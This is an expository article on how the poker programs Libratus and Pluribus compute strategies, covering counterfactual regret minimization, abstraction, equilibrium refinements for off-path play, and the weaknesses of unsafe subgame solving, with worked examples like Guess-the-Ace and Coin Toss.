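# Subgame solving and depth-limited search in the poker agents Libratus and Pluribus, and their robustness off the expected path of play

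## Poker as a problem for game-solving programs

Libratus and Pluribus are programs that play no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, better than top professionals. Both work in two stages. Before a match, the program computes a rough strategy for the whole game, using a simplified version of it. During each hand, it recomputes parts of that strategy in finer detail. Chess and Go programs have long searched ahead from the current position in a similar way, but poker players don't know the exact position because they can't see each other's cards. Game theorists call this a game of imperfect information. A good decision in poker depends on what the opponent might hold and on what the opponent can infer about one's own cards.

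### The game and its size

Heads-up poker has two players. At the start of each hand, the dealer puts a compulsory bet called the small blind into the pot, and the other player puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player receives two private cards, and the first of four betting rounds begins. Three public cards are dealt face up before the second round, and one more before each of the last two. A player can fold (give up the hand and the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise (match it and add more). If nobody folds, both players show their cards, and the player with the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public ones wins the pot. The players swap the dealer's role after each hand. The *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, which describe another poker program from the same years, give the stakes that researchers use: a big blind of 100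 chips, and 20,000 chips for each player at the start of every hand. "No-limit" means that a player may bet any whole number of chips up to everything they have left, subject to a minimum.

That freedom makes the game enormous. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted about 6.4 × 10^161 decision points. Limit hold'em, which has the same deck and deal but fixed bet sizes, has about 3.2 × 10^14. An older competition version of the no-limit game, with blinds of $1 and $2 and $400 for each player, has about 1.4 × 10^48. The current version multiplies all those amounts by fifty. The ratio of chips to blinds stays the same, so strategy should hardly change, but the count rises by more than 113 orders of magnitude because there are more whole-dollar amounts to bet. Johanson calculated that solving the larger version directly with a standard algorithm would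 require about 10^138 yottabytes of memory (a yottabyte is 10^24 bytes). Most of this size is redundant, since a bet of $101 is barely different from a bet of $99, and poker programs depend heavily on that redundancy.

### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

The decision points in these counts are information sets. An information set is the set of all situations a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen. A player dealt two aces could face any of 1,225 opposing hands. Those 1,225 situations form a single information set because the player cannot act differently in one than in another.

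A strategy assigns a probability to each legal action at every information set a player might face. These probabilities matter more than in chess because the value of a bluff depends on how often the player makes it. In their Libratus paper, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm point out that any competitive poker strategy has to include bluffs, but that a player who always bluffs plays badly.

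A best response to a strategy is one that earns the most against it, if that strategy stays fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) defines a strategy's exploitability as how much more it loses to its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would.

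In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The first player wins $1 from the second if the coins match and loses $1 to the second if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose heads half the time and break even on average. If the first player instead chooses heads 60% of the time, the second player's best response is to choose tails every time. This wins $1 in 60% of rounds and loses $1 in the other 40%, for an average gain of $0.20. The first player's exploitability is therefore $0.20 a round. It would not show up against every opponent, because the first player still breaks even against someone who chooses heads half the time.

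Poker researchers measure both win rates and exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h, the average of 1,000 when posting the big blind and 500 when posting the small blind. A rule of thumb in the *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* is that a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/h.

Poker programs aim for equilibrium because heads-up poker is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Suppose that in equilibrium the dealer's seat is worth *v* per hand on average, so the other seat is worth −*v*. The non-dealer's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the dealer's, so no other strategy would earn the non-dealer more than −*v*. A dealer who plays the equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least *v* on average against any opponent. By the same reasoning, equilibrium play in the non-dealer's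 seat earns at least −*v*. Since the players alternate seats, the two guarantees add up to zero, and a player who follows an equilibrium in both seats cannot lose on average against any opponent, though luck can still produce losing sessions of any length. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on Pluribus, give this property as the reason that solving a two-player zero-sum game means finding an equilibrium. They also stress that the guarantee does not carry over to games with more players.

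### Counterfactual regret minimization

Both programs compute their strategies with versions of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The program plays against itself many times. After each round, it calculates the regret for every action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the one the program actually played.

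Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, illustrate the update with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is $1 better, and scissors would have won, which is $2 better, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. The next strategy makes each probability proportional to the positive regret, so it plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If the player then chooses scissors and loses to rock, the round's regrets are 1, 2 and 0, the running totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. The strategy changes sharply from one round to the next, and an opponent who could follow the arithmetic would exploit it, but the average of all these strategies settles down.

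This is because regret matching, as this update rule is called, keeps total regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Once it is below some small amount ε for both players, no fixed strategy would have earned either of them more than ε a round above what they actually earned. A fixed strategy's average result against the opponent's past strategies equals its result against the opponent's average strategy, so each player's best response to that average earns at most ε a round more than the player actually earned. The game is zero-sum, so the players' actual earnings sum to zero and their two best responses together earn at most 2ε. If either player could gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy, that total would exceed 2ε. The average strategies therefore form an equilibrium to within 2ε.

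A poker player makes several decisions in a row, and a hand has far too many complete strategies to enumerate. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that it is enough to keep separate regrets at each information set. These regrets are called "counterfactual" because the algorithm weights them by the probability that the opponent's choices and the cards would lead to that information set if the player tried to reach it. The sum of the positive regrets over all information sets limits the player's overall regret, so the algorithm can reduce overall regret by reducing the regrets at each information set separately. The weight is zero wherever the opponent's current strategy never leads, so the iteration leaves the regrets there unchanged.

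The theoretical upper bound on average regret is proportional to the number of information sets and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so halving it takes four times as many iterations. To save time, Libratus and Pluribus used Monte Carlo CFR. In each simulated hand, one player tries every available action while the opponent's actions are drawn at random from the current strategy, and the players take turns in these roles. Libratus also skipped most visits to actions with very negative regret, and Brown and Sandholm credit this with a threefold speed-up.

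These refinements have not removed the need to average strategies across iterations. In most variants of CFR, the current strategy never converges to an equilibrium, as *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) notes. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) still states CFR's guarantee for the average strategy, though many versions now give later iterations more weight.

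### Abstraction and the blueprint

No version of CFR can visit 10^161 decision points. The standard approach is to solve an abstraction, a smaller game that keeps as much of the original's strategic structure as possible. Action abstraction allows only some bet sizes. Libratus's designers took most of its bet sizes from those that earlier strong programs had used most often, typically round fractions or multiples of the pot. Card abstraction groups similar hands and gives every hand in a group the same strategy. For example, a king-high flush and a queen-high flush should usually be played the same way.

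Libratus used no card abstraction in the first two betting rounds. In the third round, it sorted 55 million possible hands (a player's own cards combined with the public ones) into 2.5 million groups, about 22 per group. In the fourth, it sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million groups, more than 1,900 per group. *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm's short description of the program's architecture, reports that this grouping and the restricted bet sizes reduced the game from 10^161 decision points to 10^12. Building and solving the abstraction took about 6 million core-hours on a supercomputer.

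The blueprint is a strategy for the whole game, computed in advance on the simplified version. It is less precise where the abstraction groups many hands together, so Libratus played directly from it only in the early rounds. In the third and fourth rounds, Libratus used the blueprint to estimate each hand's value and computed a new strategy that treated every hand separately.

The blueprint is not guaranteed to be close to an equilibrium of real poker. The convergence proof for CFR assumes that players never forget what they have seen, but Libratus's abstraction discarded some information about earlier cards to make room for finer distinctions among current ones. Even an excellent solution of the abstract game can be weak in the full game. Zinkevich and colleagues solved an abstraction of limit hold'em so closely that a worst-case opponent confined to the same abstraction could win only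 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. They cautioned that this figure does not limit what an opponent outside the abstraction could win. Real opponents are always outside it, since they can see their exact cards and bet any legal amount.

### Subgames

A program that improves on the blueprint during play has to identify the part of the game that remains. In game theory, a subgame ordinarily starts from a point where the players know the exact state of the game. Poker has no subgames worth solving under that definition, because the private cards stay hidden from the deal until the hand is over.

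Brown and Sandholm define a subgame by public events, which in poker are the bets so far and the public cards on the table. The subgame starts from every combination of private cards consistent with those events and includes everything that can happen afterwards. At the start of the third betting round, for example, four public cards are showing. The first player could hold any of 1,128 hands, and for each of these the opponent could hold any of 1,035. The subgame therefore has 1,167,480 possible starting points, and neither player knows which is the actual one.

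The formal definition of a subgame in Brown and Sandholm's 2017 paper has two conditions. If a situation belongs to the subgame, so does every situation that can follow from it, and so does every other situation that either player would be unable to distinguish from it. The second condition keeps information sets whole. Without it, a solver could give a player different strategies for situations that look identical to that player. A subgame in this sense runs to the end of the hand. For Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, loosened the first condition. They required only that the subgame contain everything between any two of its situations, so it can end before the hand does.

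Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University to play heads-up no-limit hold'em. In January 2017 it beat four professionals who specialize in that game. Brown and Sandholm then developed Pluribus for six-player no-limit hold'em and published it in July 2019. Carnegie Mellon described Pluribus as a joint project with Facebook.

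## What an equilibrium strategy guarantees when the opponent makes a mistake

A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in both seats of heads-up poker cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee applies to whole hands, averaged over all the cards and choices that might occur, but it doesn't ensure good play from every point within a hand. When the opponent makes a move that their own equilibrium strategy never makes, the hand goes off path, into a situation that would have zero probability if both players followed their equilibrium strategies. The definition of equilibrium places very few constraints on how a player acts in such situations.

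### Three kinds of trouble off path

Poker programs can go wrong off path for three separate reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

An exact equilibrium can include poor play off the expected path, but this cannot bring the player's average result below the value of the game. The player only misses some of the profit that the opponent's mistake made available.

An approximate equilibrium, which is all that CFR produces in a finite time, can have serious weaknesses. A strategy with an exploitability of 10 mbb/h could still lose 10 big blinds in a situation that the opponent can bring about once in a thousand hands, and an opponent who discovers the situation can steer towards it repeatedly. Such weaknesses tend to lie off path because of how the programs train. CFR leaves regrets unchanged at decision points that the opponent's current strategy never reaches. Libratus deliberately added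 to this effect by skipping bad actions during training. Brown and Sandholm explain that decision points which never come up in actual play stop receiving updates, so the strategy can better suit the other hands grouped with them. The abstraction for Pluribus's blueprint contained 664,845,654 betting sequences, but training encountered only 413,507,309 of them, so the program learned nothing about the other 38%. At a decision point with no positive regrets, Brown and Sandholm's published training algorithm gives every action the same probability. Pluribus always computed a new strategy after the first betting round, so it did not act directly on these untrained parts of the blueprint in later rounds.

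An off-tree action is legal in the real game but missing from the abstraction, such as a bet of $150 when the abstraction has only $100 and $200. The blueprint has no response to it, so the program must either round the bet to one in the abstraction or compute a response during the hand.

More training can reduce the weaknesses in an approximate equilibrium, and a finer abstraction covers more of the bets an opponent might make. Neither fixes poor off-path play in an exact equilibrium, because that strategy already meets every condition the solver imposes.

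### Guess-the-Ace

Miltersen and Sørensen (2006), in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, illustrate the defect with a game they call Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a standard deck, and neither player sees the top card. Player 1 can either stop the game, in which case no money changes hands, or offer $1,000 to player 2 for correctly saying whether the top card is the ace of spades.

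Player 2 should say that the card is not the ace, which is right 51 times in 52 and earns $980.77 on average, while guessing the ace earns $19.23. Yet "always guess the ace" is part of an equilibrium. Any offer costs player 1 at least $19.23 on average, so player 1's best response is to stop. If player 1 always stops, player 2 earns nothing under any plan. Always guessing the ace is therefore consistent with equilibrium, which requires only that neither player could earn more by changing their own strategy while the other's stays the same.

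Now suppose player 1 makes the offer by mistake. Player 2's foolish guess still earns $19.23, which is more than the game's value of zero, so the guarantee holds. But player 2 could have earned $961.54 more. Miltersen and Sørensen describe such a player as gladly giving back any "gift" from the opponent, meaning the value the opponent gave up by an earlier mistake.

When Miltersen and Sørensen gave the game to Gambit, a software package for game theory, its equilibrium solver returned the strategy that guesses the ace every time. If player 1 stops, all of player 2's strategies are worth exactly zero, so the solver's criterion did not favor the sensible one. Miltersen and Sørensen also report that Alex Selby had earlier found essentially the same defect in a computed strategy for simplified Texas hold'em.

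### Refinements that rule out bad play off path

An equilibrium refinement is a stricter condition, met only by equilibria that also prescribe sensible play off the expected path. Game theorists have proposed several, and later ones fix flaws in earlier ones.

Subgame perfection requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game. *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) gives a small example with no hidden information. Player 1 can win $1 from player 2 immediately or pass the move. If player 1 passes, player 2 can choose to win $5 or nothing. Player 2 can plan to win nothing and the strategies can still form an equilibrium, because player 1 never passes. Subgame perfection rules out this plan because the position after the pass is a subgame, and player 2 would do better there by choosing the $5.

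Subgame perfection uses "subgame" in its ordinary game-theoretic sense, so when information is hidden, there are often few subgames to apply it to. In Guess-the-Ace, player 2 cannot tell whether the ace is on top, so no smaller subgame begins at the question, and the foolish equilibrium counts as subgame perfect. In poker, the only subgame is the entire hand, so every equilibrium is subgame perfect.

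Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection (1975) makes every situation possible by requiring players to choose every action at every information set with at least some small probability ε. These forced mistakes are called trembles. An extensive-form perfect equilibrium is a limit of the equilibria of these modified games as ε shrinks to zero. In Guess-the-Ace, player 1 must make the offer with probability at least ε, so player 2's answer affects player 2's earnings. Player 2's best response is to guess the ace as rarely as the minimum permits, and the probability of that guess goes to zero as ε does.

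The weakness of Selten's condition is that players also guard against their own future trembles, which can lead them to bad choices. Suppose player 1 can win $1 immediately or let player 2 move. Player 2 then either mistakenly pays player 1 $1.50 or lets player 1 press a green button that wins $1 or a red one that wins nothing. Letting player 2 move and then pressing green is never worse than taking the dollar, and it is better whenever player 2 slips. If every action can tremble with probability ε, however, this plan earns only (1 − ε)² + 1.5ε = 1 − 0.5ε + ε². For small ε this is less than $1, because player 1's expected loss from accidentally pressing red exceeds the expected gain from player 2 overpaying. Under Selten's condition, player 1 therefore takes the dollar. This choice is weakly dominated, meaning that another strategy does at least as well against everything the opponent might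 do and better against something. Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that Selten's idea excludes such strategies when each player makes a single simultaneous choice, but not in games with a sequence of moves.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982) uses trembles only to determine what players should believe. At each information set, including those off path, a player assigns a probability to every situation in it. The player's strategy must be optimal from that point on, given those beliefs. The beliefs must be the limit, as the trembles shrink to zero, of what Bayes' rule gives when all players take every action with at least a small probability. In Guess-the-Ace, player 1 has not seen the card, so the offer reveals nothing about it and player 2 must still put the chance of the ace at 1/52. In the only sequential equilibrium, player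 2 therefore answers "no".

A sequential equilibrium strategy responds optimally to mistakes the opponent has already made, but it may not account for mistakes the opponent might make later. Miltersen and Sørensen show this in a poker game with a three-card deck (ace, king and queen), one card per player, and at most one bet and one raise. In the equilibrium that Gambit found, player 1 checks (declines to bet) with the ace. Player 2, holding the queen, bluffs a third of the time. Player 1 then calls instead of raising, even though the ace cannot lose. A sensible opponent would never call a raise with the queen, so raising is better than calling only if player 2 might make that mistake.

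In Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984), each player allows for the opponent's future mistakes but not for their own. This gives the sensible answer in both examples. The player with the ace raises, in case the opponent calls by mistake. The player with the two buttons lets the opponent move, because that choice earns 1 + 0.5ε when there is no risk of pressing red. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, point out that a quasi-perfect equilibrium is always a sequential equilibrium and that in two-player games it never uses a dominated strategy. Farina and Sandholm report a consensus that it is a better refinement than Selten's.

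Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, prove that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium coincide in generic games, which are roughly games whose payoffs contain no special coincidences. Poker has many such coincidences, since a player who folds loses the same amount whatever cards the two players hold. The choice of refinement may therefore still matter in poker.

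### Why tiny probabilities are hard to compute with

A two-player zero-sum game can be solved exactly by writing it as a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints. The program has one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, equal to the product of the probabilities that the player's strategy gives to those actions. The program's size is therefore proportional to the size of the game tree. To compute a refinement, one adds trembles to the constraints and finds the limit of the solutions as the tremble size ε goes to zero.

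For a quasi-perfect equilibrium, Miltersen and Sørensen set the size of each tremble by requiring a sequence of *d* actions to have a probability of at least ε^*d*. Farina and Sandholm constructed a game in which using ε for every sequence fails. A player in that game can make a wrong move and then choose between a reasonable follow-up and a clearly worse one. If both follow-ups must have the same minimum probability, and the player makes the wrong move as seldom as possible, the worse follow-up takes half of the wrong move's probability, however small ε becomes. With powers of ε, the wrong move has a minimum of ε and the worse follow-up a minimum of ε², so the worse follow-up's share shrinks to zero.

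Guess-the-Ace shows the source of the numerical trouble. If player 1 makes the offer with probability ε and player 2 guesses the ace with probability *q*, player 2 earns ε × (980.77 − 961.54*q*) dollars on average. At ε = 0, every *q* is equally good. For any positive ε the best choice is *q* = 0, but at ε = 10^−10 the best and worst payoffs differ by less than a ten-millionth of a dollar. A solver that ignores differences below a millionth of a dollar would accept either choice. A large ε avoids this problem, but it can give the wrong answer in a more complicated game, because players who expect frequent mistakes have reason to play differently.

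Earlier researchers had derived formulas for an ε small enough to guarantee the correct limit. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018) found in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* that the formula gave about 10^−5883 for one small version of Leduc poker, a research game with two betting rounds. The standard number format on computers cannot represent a positive number below about 10^−324. Exact fractions can represent numbers this small, but calculating with them is extremely slow.

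Their algorithm tries much larger values of ε. It solves the linear program at a moderate ε and then tests whether the solution's basis, the set of variables used to build it, would remain optimal for every smaller value. The optimality conditions are functions of ε, so the test expands each one as a power series around zero. The first nonzero coefficient gives the function's sign for all sufficiently small ε. If every condition holds, the algorithm takes the limit exactly. Otherwise it halves ε and tries again.

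In the experiments, ε never had to be smaller than one millionth. For the version of Leduc poker that had required an ε of 10^−5883, the time to find a quasi-perfect equilibrium fell from 28 minutes to about 7 seconds. In a larger version, with 32,724 possible endings, finding a quasi-perfect equilibrium took 52 seconds and finding one of Selten's kind took 23 minutes, while the older methods had not finished after six hours. Finding an ordinary equilibrium of the same game took 5 seconds.

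Large poker programs use CFR instead of linear programs because it needs far less memory. CFR can also include trembles by giving every action a minimum probability. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) lists only two earlier algorithms that compute Selten's refinement by repeatedly traversing the game tree, as CFR does. Farina and colleagues caution that both use a fixed tremble size and do not guarantee a result near a true refinement.

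### Assuming that only the opponent makes mistakes

A computer program can follow its strategy without error, so it has little reason to plan for its own mistakes, or "trembles". Farina and Sandholm used this idea to define the one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which only the opponent trembles. It is still a Nash equilibrium, so the program keeps the guarantee that a Nash equilibrium provides.

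Dropping the program's own trembles makes the computation easier because ε then appears only in the quantity to be maximized, so the set of permitted strategies stays the same as ε shrinks. The solver can start each attempt from the previous solution, and the test for the limit has fewer conditions to check. In five small benchmark games, computing the one-sided refinement took between a fifth and two thirds as long as computing an ordinary quasi-perfect equilibrium.

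Farina and Sandholm also tried all three refinements on a real endgame from Libratus's match against professionals. It covered only the last betting round, which poker players call the river, and it allowed fewer bet sizes than Libratus had used. Even so, it had 17,700 information sets and 21,599,932 possible endings. A compression technique cut the number of nonzero entries in the payoff matrix from 21 million to about 167,000. The program then ran on a single processor thread, with these results:

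| Refinement | Where ε appears | First player's strategy | Second player's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive-form perfect (Selten) | Coefficients of the constraints | Failed | Failed |
| Quasi-perfect | Limits of the constraints and the objective | Failed | 11 min 52 s |
| One-sided quasi-perfect | Objective only | 19 min 36 s | 10 min 14 s |

The failures came from numerical instability. Farina and Sandholm described this endgame as the limit of what refinement methods could handle in 2021. It covers one situation late in a hand, with only a few bet sizes, whereas the abstraction behind Libratus's blueprint had 10^12 decision points.

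To measure what the refinement gains after mistakes, the experiment used opponents of varying quality, taken from the strategies CFR produced over a run of 10,000 iterations. It compared the refined strategy's winnings against each opponent with those of two ordinary equilibrium strategies, one from each of two commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX.

The refined strategy usually won more, but the size of the advantage varied greatly between games. Farina and Sandholm published the gains only as curves, expressed as a percentage of the game's value. The vertical axis for the poker endgame extends to 500% when the program plays first and 50% when it plays second, while the axis for Goofspiel, a bidding card game, extends to just 1%. These percentages do not translate directly into a poker win rate, because a small gain becomes a large percentage when the game's value is close to zero. The comparison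 with CPLEX in the poker endgame is also unreliable, since numerical problems probably degraded that solver's strategies. In Liar's Dice, the ordinary strategies did better against some of the opponents. An ordinary solver may happen to find an equilibrium that exploits a particular opponent's mistakes well, but this is not guaranteed.

Farina and Sandholm call the experiment a "smoke test" and say it does not prove an advantage against humans. Outside zero-sum games, a player can gain by threatening to do something that would hurt both sides. Ordinary trembling-hand refinements exclude such empty threats, but their one-sided version does not always do so.

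### Real mistakes and trembles

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, object that computing many of the standard refinements requires placing a small probability on every action and assuming that mistakes are uncorrelated. They are mainly concerned with the resulting numerical instability, but these assumptions also describe human players badly. Someone who overvalues flushes will make related mistakes throughout a session, and will make them with particular cards.

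Which hands the opponent makes a mistake with matters when the right response depends on what the opponent holds. Suppose the pot contains $100 and the opponent bets $100 where the equilibrium strategy never bets. A player with a medium-strength hand must call $100 for a chance to win $200. If strong and weak hands are equally common and equally likely to make this bet by mistake, the medium hand wins half the time and calling earns $50 on average. If human players who make this bet have a strong hand four times out of five, calling loses $40 on average.

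A refined equilibrium is still an equilibrium, and the assumptions about trembles only choose among strategies with the same guarantee. If those assumptions are wrong, the player may give back part of what the opponent's mistake was worth, but the average result over whole hands cannot fall below the game's value. Trying to predict the opponent's actual mistakes is riskier because it can mean departing from equilibrium, which professional players are very quick to exploit, according to lecture notes from MIT. Farina and Sandholm's experiment also offers some support for refinement. The CFR opponents' mistakes came from incomplete training, and the refined strategy still usually gained from them.

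Other refinements use different assumptions about mistakes. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) makes mistakes that lose more much less likely than mistakes that lose less, which is closer to how competent people err. In 2018, Farina and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether such equilibria could be found efficiently in games with a sequence of moves. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that they can be in two-player zero-sum games. ChatGPT played a substantial role in developing the proof. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) allows trembles only in actions that the other player can see, so a player treats the opponent as rational apart from the mistakes already observed. Kubíček and colleagues restrict trembles further, to a single added choice at the start of the part of the game that the program is solving.

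Undominated equilibria are an alternative that takes less computation, since they exclude only dominated strategies. Farina and colleagues cite experiments on two small artificial poker games in which undominated equilibria did as well as quasi-perfect equilibria, but doubt that this holds in general. Few poker strategies are dominated, because almost any bad play could turn out well if the opponent makes a large enough mistake later.

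### What Libratus and Pluribus used

As far as the published descriptions show, neither program used any of these refinements. Sandholm, one of Libratus's designers, writes with Farina and Gatti that its techniques approximated a Nash equilibrium and that it used no refinement to profit from opponents' mistakes. Brown and Sandholm also say that, to a first approximation, Libratus did not try to exploit its opponents.

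Brown and Sandholm's account of Pluribus reports no refinement either. Facebook AI said in its announcement that the goal was to beat human players in practice, not to reach any specific game-theoretic solution. A refinement based on trembles gives every hand at least a small chance of reaching the current situation, so the program would need a sensible strategy for every hand. Pluribus, by contrast, did not compute a strategy for hands that had zero probability given the earlier play, which Brown and Sandholm estimate made its search about four times faster.

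## Why part of a poker hand cannot be solved on its own

A chess program can choose its move by analyzing only the current position and how the game could continue from it. The best move doesn't depend on how the players reached that position or what they would have done if the game had gone differently.

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, point out that this independence saves a great deal of memory. A program that splits a game of *S* positions halfway to the end needs to hold only about √*S* of them at a time. Researchers had solved checkers, which has 5 × 10^20 positions, by 2007. Limit hold'em is smaller, with 9 × 10^17 states, but was still unsolved in 2013. The best algorithms had to keep a strategy for the whole game in memory, which would have taken hundreds of terabytes. Brown and Sandholm note that the researchers who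 essentially solved limit hold'em in 2015 did so without dividing it into parts.

A poker subgame cannot be solved independently of the rest of the game because the probabilities of its starting points depend on which hands the opponent chose to bring there. That choice depends on what the opponent could have earned with the same hands in other parts of the game.

### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm demonstrate the problem with a small game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees the result. Player 1 then chooses either Sell or Play.

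Sell leads to another part of the game, whose details don't matter here. On average, player 1 gains $0.50 from it if the coin is heads and loses $0.50 if the coin is tails. After Play, player 2 guesses how the coin landed, winning $1 from player 1 if the guess is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. Player 2 can also forfeit, but should never do so, because it gives player 1 $1 whatever the coin shows.

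Everything after Play is a subgame that can start from heads or tails. Looking only at this subgame, player 2 has no reason to prefer either guess and might guess each half the time. Player 1 can beat that strategy by selling when the coin is heads, which earns $0.50, and playing when it is tails, which breaks even on average, whereas selling would lose $0.50. Player 1 then earns $0.25 per game on average.

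To find player 2's best strategy, let *q* be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. Play then earns player 1 an average of 1 − 2*q* dollars if the coin is heads and 2*q* − 1 dollars if it is tails. Player 1 compares these amounts with the payoffs from Sell, which are $0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails.

- If player 2 always guesses heads (*q* = 1), player 1 sells heads for $0.50 and plays tails for $1, an average of $0.75.
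- If player 2 always guesses tails (*q* = 0), player 1 plays heads for $1 and sells tails for −$0.50, an average of $0.25.
- If player 2 guesses heads 25% of the time and tails 75%, Play earns exactly $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails. Player 1 does equally well with either action and averages zero.

Player 2 cannot do better than this, because player 1 can average zero by selling every time. With any other *q*, player 1 can average the difference between *q* and 1/4, which is player 2's exploitability in dollars per game.

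If the two Sell values are swapped, so that selling costs $0.50 with heads and earns $0.50 with tails, the same calculation shows that player 2 should instead guess heads 75% of the time and tails 25%. The rules and payoffs after Play are unchanged, yet the strategy that was optimal in the original game now loses up to $0.50 per game. A solver given only the subgame could not distinguish the two versions.

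In poker, Sell corresponds to any action the opponent could have taken instead of entering the subgame, such as checking instead of betting. How often a player should call a bet depends partly on how much the opponent would have earned by checking with each possible hand, and that information lies outside the subgame.

### Unsafe subgame solving

The most intuitive way to get the missing information is from the blueprint. The program assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination of private cards. It then constructs a game that starts by dealing the cards with those probabilities, solves it, and plays the solution in place of the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving.

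In a deliberately poor blueprint for Coin Toss, player 1 chooses Play with probability 3/4 when the coin lands heads and 1/2 when it lands tails. After Play, player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. If player 1 follows this blueprint, 60% of the coins that reach the subgame are heads, because 3/4 ÷ (3/4 + 1/2) = 0.6. Guessing heads then wins player 2 an average of $0.20, while guessing tails loses $0.20. A solver that assumes player 1 follows the blueprint therefore has player 2 guess heads every time.

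Whether this is an improvement depends on what player 1 does:

| Player 2's strategy after Play | Player 1's average if player 1 follows the blueprint | Player 1's average with a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | +$0.06 | +$0.50 |
| Unsafe solution (always heads) | −$0.19 | +$0.75 |
| Optimal (25% heads, 75% tails) | $0 | $0 |

The unsafe solution is the best of the three against a player 1 who follows the blueprint, earning player 2 $0.25 more per game than the blueprint does. But it costs player 2 an extra $0.25 if player 1 sells every heads and plays every tails. Although the unsafe solution removes an obvious mistake, the pointless forfeiting, it is more exploitable than the blueprint.

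The calculation fails because it treats player 1's strategy as known. Player 2 sees only the action "Play", whether the coin is heads in 60% of the cases where player 1 chooses it or in none of them. The blueprint describes one strategy player 1 might have used, but a real opponent can use a different one and can change it after noticing how player 2 responds.

A better estimate of the opponent's habits would not solve the problem. If player 2 believes one side of the coin is more likely, the best guess is always that side. If both sides are equally likely, every mixture of guesses earns the same. No belief about the coin makes "25% heads, 75% tails" the only best answer, because that mixture is meant to remove player 1's incentive to choose one action over the other, and the unsafe calculation leaves out player 1's choice.

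For the same reason, the method can fail even with a perfect blueprint. In an equilibrium of Coin Toss, player 1 chooses Play equally often with heads and tails. If the solver starts from an equilibrium in which player 1 sometimes plays, all of player 2's guesses tie, and the solver may return "always heads", which has an exploitability of $0.75. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, prove the general point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 chooses first and keeps the choice hidden. If player 1 chooses each option a third of the time, every choice gives player 2 an average result of zero. A solver may therefore have player 2 always choose rock, which player 1 can beat by switching to paper. In these games, a bad choice among tied strategies can push a player's average result below the value of the game, whereas in Guess-the-Ace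 it only gave back what the player had gained from the opponent's mistake.

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) still study the method in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, where they call it the "Bayesian gadget game" and add a penalty for moving away from the blueprint. They prove that when a program solves a whole game this way, the distance between the old and new strategies is at most the blueprint's exploitability divided by the weight of the penalty. If all of player 2's guesses are worth the same, even a small penalty makes the solver keep the blueprint's mixture. The method is still not safe, because solving a single subgame this way limits exploitability within that subgame, but exploitability in the whole game can still rise.

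### Why programs used it anyway

Poker programs relied on unsafe solving for years. *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2007) describes a program for limit hold'em that computed a strategy for the first three betting rounds in advance, which took six days and 70 gigabytes of memory. During a match, it used that strategy only for the first two rounds. When the fourth public card appeared, it updated the probability of each hand based on the betting so far and computed a new strategy for the last two rounds, usually in under a minute. Gilpin and Sandholm's program from the year before, GS1, had also solved the last two rounds during play.

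There were too many combinations of cards and betting to compute a response to each one in advance. The program waited until the public cards were dealt, so it could devote all its computation to a single situation and distinguish hands more finely. It beat GS1 in 38 of 50 series of 1,000 hands and roughly tied with the two other leading programs, Sparbot and Vexbot. These matches do not isolate the value of subgame solving, because GS1 used it too and the new program also had a better abstraction.

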